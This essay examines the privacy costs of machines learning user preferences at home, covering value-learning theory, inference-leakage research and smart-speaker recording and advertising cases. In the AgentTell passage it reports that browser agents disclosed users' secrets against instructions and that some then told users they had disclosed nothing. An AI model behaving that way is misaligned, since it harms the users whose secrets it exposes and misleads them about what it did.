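# Privacy costs of learning user values through in-home assistants and robots

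## Why would a machine need to observe home life to learn what people want?

Value learning is the attempt to get a machine to work out what people want and care about, instead of having engineers write its goals by hand. Hand-written goals tend to have small flaws that matter. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example about a vacuum-cleaning robot. If its designers reward it each time it cleans up dirt, its best plan is to keep dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

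Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the case for value learning to a general audience in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019). He proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what these are and learn about them from human behaviour. A preference here is what a person would choose among options, from pizza toppings to ways to spend a life. Russell imagines machines holding a separate preference model, a stored estimate of what someone wants, for each of the billions of people on Earth.

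A machine that learns what people want from their behaviour has to observe that behaviour somewhere. Much of the behaviour that reveals people's preferences happens at home, where they expect not to be observed. Smart speakers and household robots can observe them there.

### Working backwards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a score and searches for behaviour that raises it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program starts from observed behaviour and infers the goals that would explain it. Russell gave a household example in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). A robot sees its owner crawl out of bed, grind some brown things in a noisy machine, do something complicated with steam and milk, and then look happy. It should learn that people value coffee in the morning.

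People are not perfectly consistent, so researchers usually model them as noisily rational: a person tends to pick the better option, and does so more reliably when more is at stake. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this formula:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

The left side is the probability that a person with reward function r chooses option c. The reward r(c) measures how much the person values what c leads to, and the sum runs over every available option c′. The parameter β measures how reliably the person acts on their preferences. At β = 0 they choose at random, so an observer learns nothing from their choices. When β is very large they always take the best option, so a single choice rules out every reward function under which another option was better.

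Suppose a robot has to work out whether a resident prefers quiet or clean floors. A resident who prefers quiet will postpone the vacuuming with probability 0.8 each time the robot is about to start, while one who prefers clean floors will do so with probability 0.3. (In the formula, β times the difference in reward is about 1.4 in favour of quiet in the first case and about 0.85 in favour of clean floors in the second.) The robot starts with even odds, and by Bayes' rule each postponement multiplies the odds that the resident prefers quiet by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. One postponement raises the probability from 50% to 73%, a second to 88% and a third to 95%. If the resident lets the robot vacuum the fourth time, that multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.7 and lowers the probability to 84%.

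The calculation from three button presses relies on two assumptions, and checking either one takes more data than the presses themselves. First, the robot needs a value for β, which measures how reliably the resident acts on preferences. If this resident is twice as reliable as the robot assumed, two postponements are enough to reach 97%. A designer can estimate typical reliability only by studying many people's behavior. Second, the robot has to treat the three evenings as separate pieces of evidence. Jeon and colleagues multiply probabilities in this way only where the observations are independent once the preference is fixed. If a guest was asleep on the sofa all three nights, the evidence is closer to one observation than three, and the robot has to know about the guest to find that out.

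### The person as a partner

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in using plain inverse reinforcement learning to build helpful machines. The first is that a robot that adopted its owner's goals would try to get coffee for itself, which is easy to fix by making the robot's goal the owner's satisfaction. The harder problem is that the method assumes people act as though nobody were watching. Making coffee efficiently in front of a silent machine is a bad way to teach it. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is, and the robot would ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

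Their remedy is the assistance game, a formal model in which a machine must serve a person's goals while uncertain what they are. The human and the robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

In Russell's example, Harriet values a paperclip at 45 cents and a staple at 55 cents. If she were alone and had time to make two items, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. But a robot is watching, and it will afterwards make either 90 of one item or 50 of each. In the game's equilibrium, Harriet makes one of each, worth $1.00, and the robot correctly infers that she is nearly indifferent. It then makes 50 of each, worth $50.00 to her. If she had made two staples, it would have made 90 staples, worth $49.50, so she gives up ten cents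 on her own items to signal her preferences and gains fifty cents on the robot's.

So cooperation can replace some surveillance. The 2016 paper also proves that the robot can play optimally using only the current state of the world and its current belief about θ. The paper does not present this as a privacy result, but it means that, in theory, the robot could delete its recordings as soon as it had updated its belief and keep only the preference model.

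Practice lags behind theory. For years researchers solved assistance games only for toy problems with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. There were more than 10^400 possible plans. When the assistant built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. Real players needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than without it, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

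Laidlaw and colleagues needed a model of how people act while building, which they developed partly by imitating human play. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), which applies assistance games to chat assistants deciding when to ask a question, also acknowledges that the assistant's model of its user has to be reasonably realistic. Data on how people build in a small grid of blocks is inexpensive to collect and embarrasses nobody, but the equivalent data for a household assistant would be records of how people behave at home.

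### What each kind of evidence exposes

Jeon and colleagues show that a machine can use the same formula to learn from very different acts, because each is a choice from a set of options. Pushing a robot's arm away is a choice, and so is switching the robot off when one could have left it running. People give some of these signals deliberately and "leak" others, to use the researchers' word. The device has to observe much more of the home to collect some kinds of evidence than others.

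| Evidence | Example | What the device takes in |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | A resident tells the robot to vacuum at ten | The request, its time, and any speech the microphone catches around it |
| Corrections | A resident moves a bowl back to where it was | The robot's own action, the reaction to it, and the scene nearby |
| Answers to questions | A resident explains who drinks what | Whatever the resident decides to say, including about other people |
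| Demonstrations | A resident loads the dishwasher while the robot watches | One task in one room, in a session the resident starts and ends |
| Passive observation | The robot logs what people move, for weeks | Everyone's routine, visitors included |

Users' answers to questions may be intimate, but users choose what to reveal. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), a language model interviews the user of a kitchen robot about food, brands, social context and time of day, within a fixed number of messages. It then writes the results as numbered rules, such as serving drinks cold and never hot. The interview needs no camera, but it leaves a document that anybody could read.

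Asking questions can also be worth the trouble. A later Quanta Magazine article describes a robot unsure whether its owner would like an expensive hotel room. The robot estimates the room's value to her at anywhere from −40 to +60, with an average of +10. If every value in that range is equally likely, asking first raises the expected value to +18, because she can decline whenever the value is negative.

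Demonstrations expose more, but they also teach a robot more at the start. In the test environments Jeon and colleagues used, demonstrations were the best evidence while the robot knew little, and comparisons between two options were better later, for fine-tuning. If the same holds in real homes, a robot would benefit most from a wide view of the household in its first weeks, when its owners have had the least time to decide whether they trust it. Teaching at home can still protect other people's privacy. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) recommends it as an alternative to large-scale collection of real-world data, which it says "risks exposing private information".

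The case for passive observation is that people get tired of teaching. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, argue that instructing a robot in every action does not scale, and cite user research in which people preferred a robot that learns their habits by watching. A household robot also needs personal knowledge that no general dataset contains, which *EgoAsk* (2026) describes as who owns an object, where it belongs and when people use it. Watching one shared task can reveal some of this. *PARAssist* (2026) cites a robot that watched a person do their part of making a pizza and learned the order in which they like to work and how many items they want in the shared space.

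Patel and Chernova's own system uses much more data. It works from a running log of every object the user moves. A language model sorts the log into named goals, such as a cereal breakfast, with start and end times. Other components predict what the user will do next so that the robot can do it first. In tests on three simulated households over several weeks, the system saved 17.7% of the user's actions when the simulated user reacted to the robot, and 30.8% when the user followed a fixed script. Its mistakes forced the user to change a further 10 to 12% of actions. A robot with perfect knowledge of the user's next moves would have saved 44% and 51%, respectively.

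That benefit is real but modest, given that it requires a complete log of what somebody handles all day. It was also measured in simulation, without an actual resident. The system retrains on all past data every five days, so it does not discard data in the way the 2016 theorem would permit.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) showed that a robot can sometimes learn what people want from a single look at a room, without weeks of footage. If a robot enters a room where people have been walking about and finds a vase intact, it can infer that they took care not to break it. The method fails where people's habits left no trace. In one test, the vase stood well away from the route the resident would have taken, so the robot learned nothing about it and walked straight through it. The researchers also had to tell the robot in advance how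 its world worked and which features to consider. A picture of someone's living room is also unlikely to be anonymous.

### Russell's argument about privacy

In *Human Compatible* (pages 67 to 74), Russell writes that the smart speakers of 2019 were unintelligent because they lacked access, content and context. They could hear the user but couldn't see who the user was talking to, they didn't understand what people said, and they couldn't keep track of the user's goals and relationships. An assistant told that John is in the hospital should know that John is the user's eight-year-old son, that he isn't at home, and that someone will need to tell his school. Russell writes that an assistant with access to email, texts, phone calls and conversations in the house could form a reasonably complete picture of the user's life, perhaps better than the one a butler had of a nineteenth-century aristocratic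 family.

Russell blames the failures of smart homes on poor sensory access and an inability to follow what is going on. In the MavHome, an experimental house from 2003, residents often had to sit in the dark when visitors stayed past the usual bedtime. A house with cameras and microphones could detect that visitors were still there, or notice someone lying helpless after a fall. Russell expects the elderly and infirm to be the first to benefit from robots in the home.

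Russell raises the privacy problem himself. He thinks a personal assistant probably can't be useful if it knows nothing about its user, and probably can't be useful without pooling, which means combining information from many users to learn about people in general and about people like this one. He nevertheless denies that people must give up their privacy. He says learning algorithms can run on encrypted data through secure multiparty computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. He leaves open whether companies will adopt such technology unless legislation pushes them to. He calls it inevitable that users will trust an assistant only if its primary obligation is to them and not to the corporation that made it.

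The two "probably nots" are reasonable, and later research on home robots mostly supports them. The reassurance is weaker because it covers only the pooling of users' data. Personalisation, which means learning about a household in order to serve it, still produces a detailed model of the residents' preferences that has to be stored on somebody's hardware. Hiding users' data from one another does not by itself determine who may consult that model. On trust, Russell gives no evidence for his forecast about buyers, and by his own account hundreds of millions of people already had speakers in their homes or assistants on their phones.

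### The robot that cooks the cat

Russell is optimistic partly because he thinks the market will demand value learning early. He imagines a domestic robot looking after hungry children while their parent works late. The refrigerator is empty, so the robot cooks the family cat, because it understands the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value. The incident makes headlines within hours, and the whole domestic-robot industry goes out of business.

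Russell argues that each manufacturer has a strong reason to get values right and to support common safety standards, because one careless company could ruin all the others. He had already predicted a "values industry" in the 2015 interview. The incentive applies long before machines match human intelligence, so companies would be working on the problem while a mistake would still do limited harm, such as the death of a family pet. A robot built on his principles would not need to know in advance what to do. Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)* reports from one of his talks that the robot would call the children's mother and ask.

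Russell also sees an opposing pressure. In self-driving cars, the first company to market collects more data, improves faster and pulls further ahead, which gives companies a reason to cut corners on safety. The same pressure would apply to household robots, whose data would be about life at home.

The cat example is also weaker support for observing homes than it seems, because it is general knowledge that families do not eat their pets. Russell points to books, films and broadcasts as a vast record of human preferences, so a manufacturer can prevent that mistake without observing any customer's home. But it cannot learn from books which mug belongs to whom, or that a particular household wants quiet after nine. Patel and Chernova gave an off-the-shelf language model up to two weeks of a household's activity and asked it to anticipate the user. In the tests where the user reacted to the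 robot, the model created far more work than it saved. The model, GPT-4o mini, is small and now dated, so a current one might do much better, but its general common sense was clearly no substitute for knowing the household.

The commercial reason to watch people at home has more to do with convenience than with avoiding disaster. Russell makes this point in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* when he cites the "obvious benefits" of an assistant that quickly adapts to its owner's complex preferences. His argument does not settle whether that incentive still leads companies to solve value learning once privacy limits what they may collect.

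## What does a record of someone's preferences reveal, and to whom?

Evidence about what people want is often also evidence about facts they would rather keep private. In the earlier example, a robot inferred from three postponed vacuumings that a resident probably preferred quiet. Suppose that 5% of households include a night-shift worker, who may be asleep when the robot is due to start. These households postpone each vacuuming with probability 0.8, and the others with probability 0.3. Out of 1,000 households, about 26 of the 50 with a night-shift worker will postpone three times in a row, and about 26 of the other 950 will too. Three postponements therefore raise the probability that someone in the home works nights from 5% to about 50%, although nobody has mentioned a job. Anyone who acted on that inference would be wrong about half the time.

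Deleting the record of the button presses does not undo this, because the preference model still gives a 95% probability that the resident prefers quiet, up from 50%. Anyone who knows the starting probability can work out that the deleted evidence favoured quiet by about 19 to 1. In this example, night-shift households behave just like residents who prefer quiet, so the same evidence raises the probability of night work from 5% to 50%. Real correlations are weaker, but a real preference model also covers far more than vacuuming.

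### Private facts that researchers have inferred

In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how much an assistant reveals about its user when it acts on stored memories. They gave five AI models the memories of invented users and asked them to answer routine messages, such as one about a hotel booking or a company dinner. Some of the memories pointed to a sensitive fact, such as high blood pressure, pregnancy, a religion or financial distress. A separate language model then read only the reply and guessed what was private about the user. The researchers counted a leak if any of five sample replies revealed the fact. They subtracted the rate at which the guesser named the same fact when the assistant had no sensitive memories.

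When instructed not to overshare, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol never named the sensitive fact, but a language model told to guess it still succeeded on its first guess in 21.0% of cases. For the other four models, the rate ranged from 13.0% to 33.4%. The clues were ordinary preferences. A request for low-sodium food suggested high blood pressure, and a quiet room with blackout curtains suggested insomnia. In all of these cases, the assistant could have completed the task without using the sensitive memories. When the researchers removed the name of the condition from GPT-6.1-Sol's memories, the rate was still 20.6%. A list of someone's preferences can therefore reveal a diagnosis that appears nowhere in it. However, the users were synthetic, and a hotel clerk may be less inclined to guess than a language model instructed to do so.

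For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages in which users described their own demographics. They then used an open language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to infer each user's country, gender and age bracket. They scored it by F1, which combines how many of its answers were right with how many of the true cases it found; a perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always giving the most common answer. Most of the information useful for inferring gender and country was in the first 5% of a user's history.

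The researchers also tried to predict religion and income for 212 of the Indian users. Predictions from chat histories scored 0.71 for religion and 0.56 for income. YouTube searches gave a higher score for religion, 0.83, partly because people search for prayers and rituals. The religion scores are hard to interpret because a model that labeled every Indian user Hindu might also score fairly well.

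The errors followed stereotypes. The model treated technical questions as a sign that a user was male, and it classified about half of the women as men. It did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. A household loses privacy if its habits fit the patterns the model relies on. If they don't, it may get a false profile that it never sees and cannot correct.

Other studies suggest that health and relationships are also exposed. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model analysed 240 synthetic conversations. Its first guesses were right 80.4% of the time for demographic and socioeconomic facts and 74.6% for mental health, but only 39.6% for how often a person gets social or emotional support. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) describes a system that drew inferences about study participants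 from their phones. Family or relationships made up 9.6% of the inferences, and medical conditions 8.5%. These figures are not accuracy rates, but they show that one person's data can expose a partner or child who never agreed to share anything.

The evidence from household sensors is thinner. A table in *Evaluating Privacy Measures for Load Hiding* (2024) lists secrets that earlier papers considered detectable in a home's electricity use, including employment status, beliefs, and illness or disability. The table has no figures for how often anyone detected them correctly. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) objects to the broader idea that any mundane data can reveal any sensitive fact. It argues that such claims rely on statistical patterns, with little explanation of why the data should reveal the trait.

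Voice recordings can reveal some traits more reliably than others. The classifiers in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) inferred gender almost perfectly. They did much worse on other traits, but still better than a random baseline. According to *FeatureSense* (2025), devices that suppress speech, such as a monitor that listens only for coughs or sirens, may still leak a speaker's age, gender or ethnicity through the sound itself.

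### What a robot's behaviour gives away

An assistant can also leak information through its choices without writing anything down. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that use a web browser on a person's behalf. In one task, an agent read on one website that its user belonged to a trade union. It then registered the user for an event on another website, which offered sign-up through the union, through other organisations, or through none. The user had told the agent not to reveal personal details, and the neutral option worked just as well. Agents that had read the affiliation chose the matching organisation in 90.3% of sessions. Across 20 kinds of secret and 9,760 sessions, agents carrying a secret revealed it 61.1% of the time. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent then told the user it had disclosed nothing.

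Those agents still had the secret in their working memory, but a trained robot can leak even after its owner has deleted all the data, because training changes the robot's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that one simulated agent kept following its old route after they removed every obstacle from the map, because it had memorised the map instead of learning to navigate.

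Researchers tried to recover floor plans from the behaviour of robots trained in simulation. The attacker could query a robot's control policy but could not look inside it or see the training data. The attack started with random floor plans and trained a new robot on each. It kept the plans whose robots behaved most like the target, combined and altered them, and repeated the process. The average recovery rate was 95.83% for robots trained with one common method. The maps were small grids, and the attacker knew what the robot was rewarded for and some basic rules of architecture, so recovering the floor plan of a real home would be harder.

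A home robot's goals may be more sensitive than its map of the home, since they come from its owner's preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, works on robots as well as people. It may work better on robots, because a well-trained robot chooses more consistently and each action therefore reveals more about its goals. Even so, several different sets of goals can explain the same behaviour.

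*How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2021) tested this attack on policies trained with differential privacy, which adds noise so that changing one input within set limits makes little difference to the result. Here the input was the reward function, the numbers that define the robot's goals. The researchers trained simulated agents in 24 grid worlds, using eight private training methods and nine privacy budget settings, from very strong protection to none. An attacker who knew the grid and the finished policy then used inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the rewards.

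The error in the reconstruction did not depend on the privacy budget, and Prakash and colleagues conclude that a private policy does not guarantee private goals. The result is weaker than it sounds, because the constant error shows that extra noise made no difference, not that the attack succeeded. Some reconstructions clearly picked out obstacles and rewarding areas, while others marked dead ends as valuable or misjudged the middle of the grid. But the underlying difficulty would apply to any home robot, because the behaviour of a robot that serves its owner well has to depend on what the owner wants.

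Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*, point out that anyone who can run a personalised robot can infer the previous user's preferences by watching what it does. This may not require any mathematics. For example, if a robot has learned how one person likes their dinner, the next user can ask it to cook and see how it prepares the meal.

### Who could find out

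The harm depends on who learns the information, and the possible audiences get it in different ways.

| Audience | How they could find out | What helps against them |
|---|---|---|
| The device itself | Its sensors and preference model | Fewer sensors, or switching it off |
| The maker and its contractors | Uploaded recordings, or staff who review them | Processing data on the device |
| Other household members | The app's history, or the robot's behaviour | Separate, locked profiles |
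| Other users | A model trained on many homes, or a second-hand robot | Noise during training, or a full reset before resale |
| Businesses and colleagues | Requests the assistant makes for its user | Leaving out details they do not need |
| Intruders | Stolen files or a hijacked camera | Encryption and security updates |
| The state | A court order, or seizing the device | Legal limits, and not keeping the data |

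No single measure in the table protects against everyone. Processing data on the device keeps recordings away from the maker but does not protect against a controlling partner who has the password. Encryption can stop a thief from reading the data, but not a company that holds the keys or a court that orders the company to use them. User-specific keys, which Christie and colleagues propose for robot policies, hide one user's preferences from the next user but do not stop the robot from recording a guest.

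Information also moves between audiences. Zaman and Garimella note that chat logs now reach researchers, public datasets, courts and advertisers. A device's maker can use what it learns for advertising, as Amazon has done with its Echo speakers. In *Peeping HALs* (2010), the legal scholar Ryan Calo describes how automation removes an older limit on state surveillance. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in 1976 that governments in many countries may have done little wiretapping only because a person had to listen to each call. Speech recognition would let a machine discard the dull conversations and pass on the rest.

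### Appropriate flow or personal control

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity provides a way to judge these audiences. As Huang and colleagues summarise it, privacy is an appropriate flow of information, one that follows the norms of the social setting, rather than secrecy. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. A patient who tells a doctor about high blood pressure has lost no privacy, but if the doctor tells the patient's employer, the doctor breaks the terms on which the patient spoke.

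The main alternative treats privacy as control. *SoK* (Morel, Iwaya and Fischer-Hübner, 2025) traces this view to Alan Westin, who held that individuals should decide what information about them reaches others, when and how. The European Union's data protection law also says that people should have control of their personal data.

The two views can give opposite answers. If a resident knowingly lets the maker of a smart speaker sell guesses about the family's health, the resident has exercised control, but the flow of information may still be inappropriate. If a robot calls an ambulance for an unconscious visitor, the flow is appropriate even though the visitor did not choose it.

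Defining privacy as control also fits poorly with inference. A resident who presses "postpone" to delay the vacuuming may reveal a work schedule without choosing to, and few people could foresee everything their habits reveal. Contextual integrity avoids that problem but depends on settled norms, which household robots are too new to have. People might expect a robot to be discreet, as a butler would be, or to record nothing, like an ordinary vacuum cleaner. If norms follow common practice, companies can also change them by selling enough devices.

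The views also differ on a device that holds a detailed preference model and shares it with nobody. Westin's definition concerns information that reaches others. If a machine does not count as one of the "others", the device raises no privacy problem until somebody gains access to it. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom Calo quotes, similarly holds that watching and listening matter only if something records the information and singles it out. A stricter version of control would also require that residents can inspect, correct and delete the model, which guests and cleaners usually could not do.

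Under contextual integrity, recording is already a flow of information from the person to the device, so it can violate privacy even if the device never shares the record. A reminder device that learns when a patient takes medicine may fit the norms of care. If it also logs which friends visit the patient's teenage daughter, it may break the norms of family life even if nobody ever reads the log.

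Calo describes a harm that neither view captures well. He argues that people react to humanlike machines as if another person were present, so such a machine can take away solitude even if it collects no data. He cites an experiment in which volunteers gave about 30% more money when they saw a photograph of Kismet, a robot with an expressive face. A brief donation game is weak evidence about years of living with a robot, and people may get used to one. Still, if Calo is right, a less humanlike design might reduce this harm in a way that encryption would not.

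A robot that follows a household's preferences can reveal information about the people who live there, even if it shares no data. For example, a guest who notices that it never vacuums in the early evening can guess that somebody is asleep then.

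## What happened when smart speakers learned from speech at home?

Smart speakers gave companies their first chance to learn from ordinary home life on a large scale. Companies used them to improve speech recognition and to learn what users want. Speech recognition, which turns sound into the right words whoever is speaking, improves with recordings from many homes. Learning what users want means predicting their choices, which companies have so far done mainly to select advertisements. Most of the scandals concerned recordings that companies kept for speech recognition. Starting a profile of someone's interests took much less data, only a few dozen commands.

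### How a recording becomes training data

In 2023, the US government sued Amazon over its voice assistant, Alexa, on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), Amazon's Echo speakers start recording when they detect a wake word, usually "Alexa", and Alexa saves both an audio file and a written transcript. *Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues, 2024) explains that devices running Alexa, Google Assistant or Apple's Siri send recordings to the company's servers, which process the speech and build any profile of the user.

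Automatic transcripts contain errors, so companies have people listen to a sample of the recordings, type what they hear and mark the machine's mistakes. Engineers train the next version on the recordings and corrected transcripts, and every household benefits, including those whose recordings nobody heard. Pooling recordings works well for transcription because a stranger can check a transcript by listening, but they can't check in the same way whether someone who asked for jazz was glad to get it.

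A smart speaker makes an accidental recording when it mistakes another sound for the wake word. Suppose a household says the wake word 20 times a day and the speaker detects it 98% of the time. The speaker also hears 20,000 other words a day from residents, guests and the television, and one in 10,000 of them triggers a recording. The speaker then makes about 20 intended recordings a day and two accidental ones, so about 9% of the recordings that reach the company are accidental. A stricter detector would make fewer accidental recordings, but it would also miss the real wake word more often.

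Accidental recordings are especially useful for improving a wake-word detector, because they contain the sounds it confused with the wake word. Often somebody has to listen to a recording to confirm that it was a mistake. Companies therefore have a reason to review the recordings most likely to contain a private conversation.

### The listeners of 2019

Until 2019, few customers knew that people were part of this process. In April, Bloomberg reported that thousands of Amazon employees and contractors around the world were transcribing and annotating Alexa recordings. In July, the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a contractor and found that about 150 had started without the wake phrase. Later that month, a contractor told The Guardian that the people who graded Siri's responses regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex,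 often after accidental activations.

Google and Apple replied that reviewers heard only a small share of recordings, about 0.2% at Google and under 1% at Apple. But at 0.2%, a household that produced 22 recordings a day would have a stranger listen to one about every three weeks.

All three companies changed their practices within months. Amazon added a setting that let customers refuse human review. Google paused its reviews and then asked users to confirm that they agreed to them. Apple suspended its programme, apologised, and resumed it with its own employees, using only recordings from people who had opted in. According to 9to5Mac's *Amazon and third parties use Alexa voice data for ads*, voice data sharing has been off by default on Apple's devices since 2019. Apple's change went further than Amazon's, because Amazon's review programme still included owners who never opened the settings.

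The lawsuits over accidental recordings took much longer. Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a settlement filed at the end of December 2024, with claimants offered up to $20 per device. Google agreed to pay $68 million in a settlement filed in January 2026. Both companies denied wrongdoing. Because they settled, neither case established how often the assistants recorded people by accident or what happened to the recordings.

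### The US case against Amazon

The FTC's case was about how long Amazon kept recordings and whether it deleted them when customers asked. By default, Amazon kept audio and transcripts indefinitely, even if the customer stopped using the account. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles, each with a name, birth date and gender. The FTC alleged that Amazon had broken the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which forbids companies from keeping a young child's personal information longer than reasonably necessary.

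Amazon gave three reasons for keeping children's recordings: to respond to their requests, to let parents review them, and to improve speech recognition. The FTC answered that Amazon needs a recording for only a few seconds to respond to a request, and that the other two purposes don't require keeping it forever. In its complaint, the FTC also called the recordings "a valuable data bank" for training Alexa to understand children, because their accents and speech patterns differ from those of adults.

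According to the FTC, until mid-2019 Amazon also kept the transcript when a user deleted a voice recording. It removed only the audio and continued to use the transcript to improve its products. The transcript disappeared from the user's screen along with the play button, so the user would assume that both the text and the audio were gone.

Amazon had similar trouble with location data from the Alexa app. In February 2018, it discovered that it was keeping data that users had deleted. It marked the problem as corrected that October, found in April 2019 that it was not, and was still discovering new deletion errors in early 2022. The leftover copies sat in secondary storage that deletion requests did not reach. The sequence looks more like carelessness than a plan, but employees regularly used those copies to improve Alexa.

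Between August 2018 and September 2019, about 30,000 Amazon employees could open Alexa users' voice recordings. Roughly half of them had no business need to do so, and many did not work on Alexa products.

Alexa could also store facts that a child asked it to remember. Courthouse News reported on a separate complaint to the FTC from children's advocates, who filmed a child telling an Echo about her walnut allergy. An adult then tried to delete all of the child's information, but when the child asked what Alexa remembered, it still mentioned the allergy. Stored facts raise a different problem from leftover transcripts, because a parent may well want Amazon to delete recordings of a child's voice but want the device to retain the allergy information. A single delete button does not allow that.

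Amazon settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. It agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty, which is about $31 for each child's profile, or about 35 minutes of Amazon's revenue at the annual rate given in the complaint. According to the Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, Amazon must also delete children's profiles unused for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep them, and explain its retention and deletion practices to users.

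The FTC said the order bans Amazon from using voice and location data "subject to consumers' deletion requests" to create or improve any data product. This is the order's most important term for machine learning, but it still allows Amazon to train on recordings that nobody has asked it to delete. The FTC's summary of the order also includes no requirement to retrain or destroy models already trained on the disputed speech.

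Three FTC commissioners wanted the wider industry to learn that "Machine learning is no excuse to break the law," as Bedoya (2023) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*. He also wrote that companies must lawfully collect and keep the data they use to improve their algorithms. That principle would matter a great deal for household robots, because their makers could also argue that more data will always help. But it lets a company keep recordings for years if no law sets a limit and the customer has agreed.

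### What Amazon learned about people's interests

None of this required Amazon to work out what users wanted. The best evidence on whether it did comes from outside researchers. In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues (2022) set up nine Echo speakers for nine invented personas, each with one interest, such as pets, dating or religion. Each persona had its own Amazon account and internet address. A synthetic voice talked to the 50 most-reviewed Alexa apps, known as skills, in the category matching each persona's interest. A tenth account, the control, used no skills.

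The researchers then visited 200 websites with each account's browser and recorded how much advertisers bid to show it an advertisement. Advertisers usually bid more for visitors they know something about, so higher bids suggest that information from the Echo influenced the advertising. Installing the skills made no clear difference to the bids, but using them did.

| Persona | Median bid, compared with the control | Significantly higher bids? | Interests Amazon disclosed |
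|---|---|---|---|
| Pets and animals | 5.2 times | Yes | None |
| Religion and spirituality | 4.0 times | Yes | None |
| Connected car | 3.3 times | Yes | None |
| Dating | 3.3 times | Yes | None |
| Navigation and trip planning | 3.3 times | Yes | None |
| Fashion and style | 3.0 times | Yes | Fashion, beauty, video |
| Smart home | 2.4 times | No | Electronics, DIY, kitchen, pet supplies |
| Wine and beverages | 2.2 times | No | None |
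| Health and fitness | 1.9 times | No | Electronics, DIY |

The study became known for a larger figure, bids up to 30 times higher. That figure compares the health persona's highest bids with the control's average bid. Overall, the health persona's bids were not significantly higher than the control's.

The last column of the table, which comes from files the researchers requested from Amazon, fits the bids poorly. Only one of the six personas with significantly higher bids had any interests listed, and some listed interests were odd, such as DIY tools for a persona that had only installed fitness skills. Either Amazon's files were incomplete or advertisers were responding to something else. Still, the fashion persona's file shows that Amazon inferred interests from conversations with an Echo, a practice its Alexa privacy pages did not mention at the time.

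The evidence that Amazon shared Echo data with other companies is weaker. Iqbal and colleagues found that 41 advertisers had matched their browser identifiers with Amazon's, and that these partners tended to bid more than other advertisers. But the partners' average bid was also about three times higher than other advertisers' for the control account, which had no skill use to share.

In Tom's Guide's *Amazon Echo voice data used for ad targeting, researchers say*, an Amazon spokesperson confirmed that if someone asks Alexa to order paper towels or play a song, the record of that request may influence the ads they see on Amazon and elsewhere. The spokesperson also called many of the study's conclusions inaccurate or speculative and said that Amazon does not share Alexa requests with advertising networks. Amazon can use the requests to target ads without sharing them because it runs its own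 advertising business. After the researchers released their findings, Amazon updated its privacy pages to disclose that it uses Echo interactions to target ads. IAPP's *Class-action lawsuit alleges Amazon's Alexa uses voice commands to send targeted ads* (2022) reports that customers sued over the practice within months.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues later tested which kinds of speech affect the profile. They ran 1,171 experiments over 20 months, using new accounts that asked questions on a chosen theme. They then requested the data each company held. For Alexa, they tested seven interests with ten accounts each. When the accounts asked only factual questions, Amazon assigned none of the expected interests. When the accounts gave commands, such as adding a product to a shopping list, Amazon assigned the right interest every time, after about eight days on average.

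It takes little insight to conclude that someone who keeps adding pet products to a list is interested in pet supplies, so the perfect score is not very impressive. But it does show that a company can build a profile without most of what a microphone picks up. Amazon could build this one from a log of completed commands, and deleting the audio would not remove it. The Mozilla Foundation's *Amazon Echo Dot* gives the example of someone who buys a pregnancy test through Alexa and then deletes the recording, which still leaves Amazon with a record of the purchase.

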